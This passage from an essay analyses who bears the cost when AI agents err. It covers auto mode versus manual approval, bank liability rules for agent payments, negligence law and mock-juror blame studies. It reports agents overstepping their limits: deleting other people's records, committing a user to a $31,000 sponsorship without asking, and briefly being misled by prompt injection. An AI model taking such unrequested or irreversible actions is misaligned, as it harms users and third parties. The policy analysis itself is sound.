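One objection is that Anthropic benefits when its agents work without interruption. It advertises auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours, and customers who pay by use will pay more if they do. But subscribers pay a flat rate, so their extra use takes computing power without bringing in more revenue. Thezvi's *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering outside agents such as OpenClaw under its subscriptions because demand had outgrown capacity. Anthropic probably still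 gains overall from increased use, since heavy users may buy larger plans.

That interest may affect which comparisons a company publishes, even if its safety figures are correct. Anthropic compared auto mode with paid testers and with ordinary users clicking through prompts, but not with people who review carefully. It calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for such people.

The worked example shows why even a careful reviewer might rationally switch to automated review. Suppose a user reads each action for five seconds and catches every harmful one, while automated review catches 83%. Switching leaves the user about five cents better off per action, because the time saved is worth more than the added risk to them. Society as a whole loses about 12 cents per action, because other people no longer benefit from the user's care.

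With these values, reading every prompt is better for society than automated review only if the person catches about 90% of harmful actions. Few reviewers are likely to do that, and no group came close in the experiments on reviewing commands. A more practical arrangement is to leave auto mode on and add rules that still force a prompt before a few serious actions, such as changing a live system. Claude Code allows this, though users have to set up the rules themselves.

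### When safer agents get used more

Another objection is that a safer agent may cause more total harm because people use it more. Total harm is the number of sessions times the average harm per session. If a new safeguard divides the average harm per session by *k*, total harm still rises if the number of sessions grows by more than a factor of *k*.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm was about 2.6 times as common under manual approval as in auto mode. If the same ratio held for all sessions, which nobody has shown, switching from manual approval to auto mode would increase total harm only if use rose to more than about 2.6 times its earlier level. A 25% rise in use, matching the extra output that Anthropic reports for auto mode users, would leave total harm at about half its earlier level.

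However, output may understate how much agent activity has grown. If people gave Claude nine times as much work, in line with the longer uninterrupted stretches that Vorwerck reports, total harm would be about 3.5 times what it was before. The change of mode alone is unlikely to cause that much growth, but Nuro now runs research agents overnight, which adds hours of work that nobody would have supervised under the old default.

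Each session can also become more dangerous. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It argues that better safeguards have made failures less likely, but that a failure could now do more damage. If a safeguard halves the chance of an accident and the user responds by granting access that triples the possible damage, the expected harm per session rises by half.

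More use also brings more benefits, so a rise in total harm doesn't by itself make a safeguard a mistake. A company that finishes twice as much work may reasonably accept a few more damaged files of its own. But if the extra accidents expose its customers' data, those customers may get little of the benefit in return. Some of the growth may also come from people switching from bypass mode, and for them auto mode replaces riskier use.

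When people use agents more because they feel safer, limits on access protect them better than a low error rate does. If an agent can reach only one project folder, running it for longer doesn't put the customer database at risk. But an automated reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions will let through about twice as many when the agent attempts twice as many.

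## Payment rules: who pays when an agent misspends the user's money

When an AI agent misspends a user's money, a bank may have to refund it, unlike the loss of a file with no backup, which can't be reversed. The user's private loss therefore depends on payment rules as well as on the agent. A user who expects a refund has less reason to check each purchase, much as bank customers in Herley's account had little to gain from avoiding phishing.

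### What Regulation E covers

Regulation E is the US federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer, such as a thief's purchase with a stolen debit card. A transfer is unauthorised if another person starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it.

The customer's share of the loss depends on how soon they report it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* gives these limits for a lost or stolen card or password:

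| When the customer reports | Most the customer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on transfers made between day 60 and the report |

The higher limits apply only to transfers that a faster report would have prevented. In one official example, a customer learns on Monday that a thief has their card but waits until Friday to report it. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer owes $50 of the first amount and all of the second, or $150 in total. Many customers owe nothing, because card networks typically promise zero liability for unauthorised debit payments (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*).

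A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, gives the example of a customer who writes the PIN on the card. A contract can't raise the limits either. Liability depends only on how soon the customer reports the theft, so customers have much more reason to read their statements than to guard their cards.

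### When an agent's payment counts as authorised

Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. According to the official commentary, this applies even when the person exceeds their permission. If a customer lends a brother a debit card for groceries and he buys a television, the customer bears the whole cost.

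A bank can argue that a user who gives an agent a password has done the same thing. The comparison isn't exact, because the regulation refers to a person and an agent is software. But if the agent is only a tool, the user arguably started the payment, which would also make it authorised. A user who keeps and uses the unwanted purchase has an even weaker case, because they have received a benefit.

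The user has a much better case when a criminal steals the password from the agent's provider, because the criminal is another person whom the user never gave permission. Trusting a poorly protected agent then looks more like writing the PIN on the card. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because the criminal misleads an agent that already has permission. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, helps users in such disputes by requiring the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised.

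These arguments are not settled law. Financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

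### The banks' terms of autumn 2026

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. That month, JPMorgan and Bank of America announced that customers were responsible for what such agents did. Citi, PNC and Citizens followed in November, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post relaying a TechCrunch report.

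Citi reportedly holds customers responsible even if a third-party agent leaks their password or hackers take it over. Customers who use Citi's own agents don't take on this added liability. The reason may be that Citi has more control over its own software, but the exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agents over a competitor's.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The relevant section of the terms, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), is worded more firmly and treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". Customers must supervise the agent, withdraw its access when necessary and keep proof that they did so. The bank doesn't screen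 agents' transactions, even for signs of prompt injection. Its definition of an agent includes software that isn't autonomous, so a script that pays the same bill every month could count.

Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats payments made by someone the customer has authorised as the customer's own, "including those you did not want or intend". Law Insider, a database of contracts, lists a clause from other banking agreements that treats outside services for downloading account data as the customer's agents and holds the customer responsible for their transactions.

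The new liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", which limits their effect. If the law treats a payment as unauthorised, Wells Fargo can't avoid the $50 cap by calling it authorised in a contract. If the customer would have been liable anyway, as with the brother and the television, the terms add little. They matter most when it's disputed whether the customer authorised the payment, and they may also discourage customers in those cases from claiming refunds they're legally owed. Business customers have fewer grounds for a claim, because Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts.

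Regulators had made no public decision on the terms by early December. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) describes growing scrutiny, and PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance throughout the year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite.

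### A $900 purchase outside the user's instructions

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a $90 hotel room, and the agent instead pays $900 for a non-refundable suite on the wrong date. The agent normally asks the user to confirm each purchase. This takes 30 seconds, or 50 cents of the user's time at $60 an hour. One purchase in 500 goes wrong like this. When asked to confirm, the user catches 60% of these errors, roughly the share of overreach that Yan's participants blocked when they approved every action. The other values are invented.

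Under reimbursement, the user pays the first $50 and the bank pays the other $850, assuming the law treats the payment as unauthorised and the user reports it promptly. Under customer liability, the user pays the full $900. The table gives the user's average cost per purchase, including the time spent confirming.

| Rule | Confirmation on | Confirmation off | Cheaper for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
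| Reimbursement | $0.54 | $0.10 | Off |
| Customer liability | $1.22 | $1.80 | On |

If the bank reimburses misspent money, the user saves 44 cents per purchase by turning confirmation off, but the bank's expected loss rises by $1.02. Together, they would be 58 cents better off per purchase if the user kept confirmation on. Turning it off would still be rational for the user even if claiming the refund took two hours of their time, worth $120.

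Confirming may also weaken the user's claim to a refund. Someone who clicks "approve" on a $900 payment without reading it has probably authorised it. If so, confirmation costs this user $1.22 per purchase under reimbursement too, because they bear the full loss from every error they miss. Tying refunds to whether the user approved the payment can therefore reward users for skipping confirmation.

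Making users pay for an agent's errors gives them a reason to keep confirmation on only if they catch at least 28% of those errors. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, confirming would cost $2.06 per purchase, compared with $1.80 with confirmation off. A wrong price is probably easier to notice than a dangerous command, but a wrong date or a dishonest seller may not be, especially if the user sees only the agent's description.

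A spending limit helps under either rule. If setting a $200 limit takes a minute of the user's time, worth $1, and stops every $900 error, the user recovers that $1 on average after one purchase under customer liability and after ten under reimbursement. Refunds mainly discourage checks that take time at every purchase, so users lose less protection when they stop confirming purchases if the product has a limit that is easy to set.

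### Who takes more care under each rule

Refunds reduce users' care but give the bank a reason to prevent errors. Suppose the bank could build an automatic check that costs 5 cents per purchase and stops half of the $900 errors. If the user in the example has turned confirmation off and the bank must reimburse errors, the check saves the bank 85 cents per purchase after its cost. Under customer liability, the bank saves nothing, and the user, who would gain 90 cents per purchase, can't install the check on the bank's systems. The bank might still build it to attract customers, if they compare such protections when choosing a bank.

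The bank may not have the information the check needs. As PYMNTS points out, a bank can see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A $900 hotel bill is a mistake for one customer and an ordinary business trip for another. A record like Link's spend requests would help. A bank that has to pay for agents' mistakes might also block agents altogether, which would prevent the losses but deprive users of agents that work well. Wells Fargo has reserved the right to block agents.

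The agent's provider can often prevent overreach better than the bank can, because it can compare the purchase with the user's request. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel PYMNTS covered argued that AI providers should cover the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would reward providers for building better checks. It would also require reliable records, because users who regretted a purchase could claim that the agent had misunderstood them. Vague instructions would also cause honest disputes.

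The history of cash machines suggests that liability rules can strongly affect how careful banks are. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compared the United States, where banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could disprove the customer's claim, with Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers had to prove the bank wrong. Banks there became careless and later suffered waves of fraud. American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, and a customer can't prevent a fault inside a cash machine, whereas a user can at least limit what an agent spends. Still, the comparison suggests that making customers liable doesn't necessarily reduce losses.

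There is no comparable evidence for AI agents. To test whether refunds change how careful people are, researchers could give them real money to spend through an agent and refund only some of them for the agent's mistakes.

### How British rules differ

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 also limit customers' losses. A customer generally owes no more than £35 when someone else uses a lost or stolen card, but can owe the whole amount if their gross negligence exposed the card or its security details. Someone who gave an agent a password despite clear warnings might therefore lose protection in the UK that they would keep in the United States. This gives British users more reason to be careful, but it also lets banks dispute whether they were careful enough.

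The British regulations also depend on whether the customer consented to the payment, so an agent that exceeds its instructions raises much the same difficulty as in the United States. But when a regulated service starts bank payments on a customer's behalf, the bank refunds any unauthorised payment first, then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. A similar rule for AI agents would spare users from working out which company caused the error, while leaving the cost with that company. The existing rule may not cover an agent that logs in with the user's password.

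Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund many customers whom fraudsters tricked into authorising a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. So a refund rule can cover payments the customer approved. This one covers fraud, though, and wouldn't help a user whose agent booked the wrong hotel by mistake.

### Harm to people outside the payment

Payment rules divide the loss between users, banks and sellers. In the model, they change the private loss but not the liability share for harm to strangers. Suppose an agent reserves rooms at 20 small hotels for the same weekend and cancels 19 of the reservations at the last minute. If the cancellations are free, the user has no loss for the bank to refund, and neither Regulation E nor Wells Fargo's terms compensate the hotels for their empty rooms.

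Customer liability might incidentally protect the hotels if a user who checks the price of each booking also notices that there are 20 of them. A spending limit might not, because each booking could fit within it. The clause in Law Insider's database requires the customer to protect the bank against losses to "any third person", but it doesn't promise that person anything. The hotels would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or product liability, to recover their losses from the user or the agent's provider.

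## Liability for harm to other people

The hotels with empty rooms, like a colleague whose database an agent wiped, can usually recover their losses only by suing. The threat of a lawsuit gives a user a reason to keep safeguards on only to the extent that the user expects to pay. The liability share in the model measures that extent.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, people who cause harm pay for it only if they were careless, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that either rule can lead people to take the right amount of care when only their own conduct affects the risk. Under strict liability, they take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because they would otherwise pay for that harm. Under negligence, they take the care courts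 require, because then they don't have to pay.

Under a test that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevents. In the worked example, reading a prompt costs 8.3 cents. If the user catches 13.6% of harmful actions, reading prevents an expected 13.6 cents of harm to other people, so skipping it is careless. Skipping it is not careless if the user catches only 5%, because reading then prevents only 5 cents of expected harm.

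Shavell's main point was that negligence and strict liability have different effects on how much people do. In the worked example, automated review misses 11% of harmful actions, and the missed ones cost other people an average of 11 cents for every action the agent takes. If courts regard automated review as careful enough, the user pays none of this under a negligence rule, and so gains from running the agent for any work worth more than about 2.4 cents per action. Under strict liability, the work would have to be worth more than about 13.4 cents per action, which is also the point at which society gains from it.

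Strict liability can make victims less careful. A colleague who expects full compensation for lost files has less reason to back them up. Courts can correct this by reducing compensation for careless victims.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff asked which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison.

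The provider can usually prevent harm at lower cost than the user when a good reviewer would recognise the command as dangerous. In the worked example, users spend about 51 cents' worth of time reading prompts for each dollar of loss they prevent. Automated review costs less than a cent per dollar, including the time users lose when it wrongly blocks a command. The provider also learns from accidents across many sessions, while a single user may never have one.

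The user is better placed than the provider to prevent harm when the danger depends on something the provider can't see, such as whether a project folder connects to a live customer database. Connecting the agent to a test copy instead might take ten minutes, and only the user or the user's employer can do it.

Who should be liable can also depend on which safeguards the provider offers. If an agent comes with good automated review, a user who bypasses it could have avoided much of the harm for a fraction of a cent per action. Calabresi's principle therefore supports making the provider pay if it offers only a stream of unreadable prompts, and making the user pay if they turn off a cheap, effective safeguard.

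### When the threat of a lawsuit is weak

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives two reasons why liability may fail to make people careful. They may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or they may escape a lawsuit.

Suppose a volunteer with $5,000 in savings uses an agent to manage a charity's donor list. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that the agent leaks the list and causes the donors $500,000 of harm. Isolating the agent for $100 would remove this risk and save the donors an average of $500 a year. But the volunteer can lose no more than $5,000, or $5 a year on average, so the threat of a lawsuit isn't enough to justify the $100.

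Victims also have to find out who harmed them, which the matplotlib volunteer couldn't do until the operator came forward. Even a victim who finds out has little reason to sue over $200, although a thousand such victims would have lost $200,000 in total.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. If a court would put 60% of the loss on the user, but victims trace the user in half of cases and sue in a fifth of those, the liability share is 6%. Courts could in theory make up for the missing lawsuits by awarding ten times the loss in the cases they see, but larger awards wouldn't further deter users who can't pay the ordinary ones.

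### Is it careless to use bypass mode?

A person suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) says foreseeability is difficult here because a user can't predict which steps an agent will choose, and a developer can't predict which error a model will make. Some scholars reply that it is enough to foresee the general type of failure. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty to take care, but thinks it doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

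Users of bypass mode have a weak argument that they did not foresee the harm. Claude Code users accept responsibility in a dialog, which is an agreement with Anthropic. The agreement gives other people no rights, but someone who is harmed could use it as evidence that the user knew about the risk.

Whether a user was careless to turn off an agent's prompts should depend on whether they followed the maker's advice to isolate the agent. A user who didn't could point out that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but courts generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not as proof. None of the court cases Yao discusses involves a user who turned off an agent's prompts.

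The victim may find it harder to prove that the bypass caused the harm. They normally have to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the user had taken reasonable care. If people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the user can argue that reading the prompt would probably have made no difference. A court might answer that a reasonable person reads attentively and would have noticed. The user's argument is much weaker if the product offered automated review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Good automated review may therefore increase the legal risk of choosing bypass mode.

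In California, a user can't escape liability just by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. State law AB 316, approved in October 2025, rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. The law doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between user and developer.

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes on the job. This helps victims, because employers have more money, but it leaves the employee's share of the liability close to zero. The employer therefore has more reason than the employee to block bypass mode.

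### A real chance to check

Yao would use the log of instructions, approvals and actions to divide the blame according to how the user and the agent worked together. In the leading example, which the New York Times reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

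Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, while an employer who controls the methods generally is. Heyneman chose the goal, but the agent chose whom to contact and what to offer. Liability then depends mainly on whether the interface gave him a meaningful chance to check a large financial commitment before the agent made it. If it didn't, the developer or another company that supplied the agent may be liable. If he had knowingly given the agent a general power to sign contracts, he might share the blame.

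The comparison with a contractor applies only while the agent is pursuing the user's goal by means the user didn't authorise. If the log shows that the agent adopted a goal of its own, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for private purposes. Then the user is no longer responsible for the agent's conduct, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

In Yao's framework, choosing an autonomous mode can increase the user's share of the fault if the choice was informed, specific and suited to the risk, but it doesn't by itself settle who is liable. Permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing damaging claims about a third party. Yao wants agents to ask for confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.

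The framework is a proposal, and the Davos case is a poor test of how it handles harm to strangers, because Heyneman himself bore most of the known loss. A user can accept a risk to their own money but can't waive the rights of people who never agreed to that risk. The comparison with a contractor is also incomplete, because a victim can sue a careless human contractor but not an AI agent. If the user isn't liable, the victim depends entirely on the developer for compensation.

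Courts that test whether the user had a chance to check may also overestimate how carefully users do so. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation prompts. A company could satisfy the test with a clear prompt that most users approve by reflex, and the victim would be no safer. Courts would judge the risk more accurately if they asked how often people catch harmful actions with that design.

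### What the EU's product liability law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, even if they weren't careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or the product obviously malfunctions. They can also ease the burden of proof for a victim who faces excessive technical difficulty.

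ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. The directive's introductory notes exclude purely financial losses and privacy violations. These limits exclude much of the harm that agents are likely to do to others.

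| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a relative's family photos | Yes, including the expense of recovering them |
| An agent wipes a colleague's customer database | No, because it is work data |
| An agent leaks strangers' personal data | No, though data protection law may help |
| An agent leaves hotels with empty rooms | No, because the loss is purely financial |
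| An agent publishes an attack on someone | Only for medically recognised psychological harm |

The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, so people harmed by an agent such as OpenClaw may have no claim under it against the agent's makers. A company that builds such software into its own commercial product can still be liable.

The effect of a user's carelessness depends on who suffers the damage. If a defective agent in bypass mode deletes the user's own photos, a court may reduce or refuse the user's compensation because the user was partly at fault. If the agent deletes a relative's photos instead, the user is normally a third party to the claim, and the user's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the relative. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of that money from the user.

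The manufacturer also can't avoid this liability through its terms of use, so a dialog in which the user accepts responsibility doesn't protect it from the injured person's claim. According to the introductory notes, warnings can't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. Approving prompts by reflex fits that description well.

It is harder to say whether bypass mode makes a product defective. A manufacturer would struggle to call the mode's use unforeseeable, because it built the option and many people use it. But the victim must also show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court might decide that the public isn't entitled to expect much protection in a mode that plainly offers none. The victim would have a better case if users could turn on the mode outside a sandbox without any obstacle.

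The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the EU's existing AI Act is enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, talks with one of the Socialist members about the gaps that the withdrawal left. The calls mainly concern AI companies, so any resulting law would affect a user's choices mostly through the products those companies build.

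### How mock jurors divide the blame

In the United States, a jury often decides how to divide fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US adults with college degrees to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases involving an AI system.

One case closely resembles a real agent accident. Two business owners share a web server. One asks an agent to speed up a restaurant's website, without mentioning that the server also holds the other owner's data. The agent finds the server full and deletes old order records without asking. Most of the records belong to the other owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups and loses $100,000.

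Participants divided the fault three times:

1. They split it between the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and they split it again without the AI.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into payments and could revise their answer, while a calculator showed who would owe what.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case, and it received some of the blame in 37% of the answers about the deleted records. When the AI was no longer an option, its share of the blame often went to someone other than the company. In 71 of the 97 answers where the AI had received blame (73%), the victim's share, the user's share or both rose.

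Some of that increase is automatic, because the remaining shares have to add up to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also compared the answers with a proportional split of the AI's share. By this measure, 26 of 95 answers (27%) shifted extra blame to the victim or the user. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, a proportional split would have given the victim about 12%, but the participant chose 25% and lowered the company's share to 30%. If courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, that victim would recover at most $75,000 of a $100,000 loss instead of about $88,000.

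In the case of the deleted records, participants assigned the neighbour an average of 41% of the fault when the AI was left out of the calculation. With that share, the neighbour could recover about $59,000 under the most lenient rule. Some US states deny all compensation to a victim who bears half the fault, and a few deny it to a victim who bears any.

Learning about such thresholds rarely changed the verdict. Participants moved across a threshold in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) after learning about it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) after learning only rules without thresholds. After statistical adjustment, knowing about a threshold made an outcome favouring the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

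The experiment has no comparison group for the step in which the AI dropped out, so some people may have changed their answers just because they thought about the case again. The 73% figure measures a problem only if the company should take on all of the AI's blame, which is a moral and legal judgement. Real jurors also discuss a case before they decide.

More importantly, no user in the experiment had switched off a safeguard. In the case of the deleted records, the agent had no feature for asking permission. Jurors would probably blame a user more for turning such a feature off, but finding out how much more would require testing the same case with only that fact changed.

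### Which rules would change a user's choice

Liability adds very little to what the user has at stake in a single prompt. In the worked example, with a liability share of 6% and a detection rate of 13.6%, reading one prompt saves the user an expected 0.8 cents in compensation and 2.7 cents in private loss, but costs 8.3 cents.

The same liability share matters much more when the user chooses the settings. Across 25,000 actions a year, automated review would save the user an expected $1,335 in compensation and cost about $175, including the time lost when it wrongly blocks an action. The four main proposals also differ in how much they affect the provider.

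| Rule | At the prompt | When the user chooses settings | On the provider's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| User liability | Little effect | Strong effect if the user expects to pay | Indirect, through what customers want |
| Provider liability | No direct effect | Only through limits the provider sets | Strong effect |
| Shared fault | Little effect | Some effect | Some effect |
| Compulsory insurance | Almost no effect | Strong effect if premiums depend on settings | Some effect if premiums depend on the product |

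User liability would most affect the behavior of people who have protected themselves but not others, such as the operator in the matplotlib case. In the worked example, a user with no private loss would gain from automated review if they expected to pay just 1% of the external loss, but would have to expect to pay 61% to gain from reading every prompt. Even a weak threat of liability can therefore be enough to justify a safeguard that takes little time or money, provided the user knows about the threat.

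Criminal penalties could deter people who have no money to lose. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails, and strict liability for users when a risk is common knowledge. Krook is concerned with agents that commit crimes, and turning off a prompt through an official setting is a much milder act. An offence that covered every use of bypass mode would also punish people who run agents harmlessly in containers. If lawmakers want to penalise bypass, they should limit the penalty to cases where the agent can reach other people's systems or data.

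**Provider liability** works even if users never think about the law. In the earlier comparison of auto mode's checks, the more lenient version left users about $600 better off per 10,000 actions but caused $1,040 more harm to other people. A provider that valued its customers' gain in full would still choose the stricter version if it had to pay for more than 58% of that extra harm. It might also refuse to start bypass mode outside a sandbox. But the provider can't see every danger, and users who expect the provider to pay have less reason to mention that a database is live. Some users might also move to free agents with no company behind them.

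Shared fault gives both sides a reason to be careful, but courts could divide it in a way that rewards the wrong choice. In Yao's framework, a user who knowingly approves a harmful step takes on more responsibility than one who was never prompted. If courts treated every click as knowing approval, a user who kept the prompts on and clicked by reflex could be worse off than one who let the agent run under its default settings. Courts can avoid this by considering what the prompt made clear and by also counting an informed choice of bypass mode against the user.

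Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI, so that a victim can collect all the compensation from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a jury puts 20% of a $100,000 loss on the victim, 70% on a user without money and 10% on the provider. The victim would get $10,000 if each party paid only its own share, and $80,000 under joint liability. The provider would have a strong reason to prevent careless use, but the user, who can't pay either way, would have no new reason to be careful. The proposal also wouldn't help victims when jurors shift the AI's blame onto them.

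**Compulsory insurance** addresses the problem of users who can't pay for the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell found that how it affects people's care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can't tell whether someone reads prompts, but it could check whether bypass mode is on. If one action in 100,000 were harmful, a year of use in the worked example would cause other people an expected $2,500 of harm in bypass mode and $275 under automated review. A premium that reflected this difference would give the user a good reason to switch to automated review, while a flat premium would leave the insurer to pay for the user's carelessness.

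Yao suggests that insurers could use agents' logs to set premiums, and notes that insurers have begun to sell AI liability cover to small businesses. Making individuals buy it would be much harder. Governments can enforce car insurance because cars have number plates, but nobody registers an agent on a home computer. Insurance is easier to enforce among businesses, because a customer can ask a supplier for proof of cover before giving the supplier's agent access to a database.
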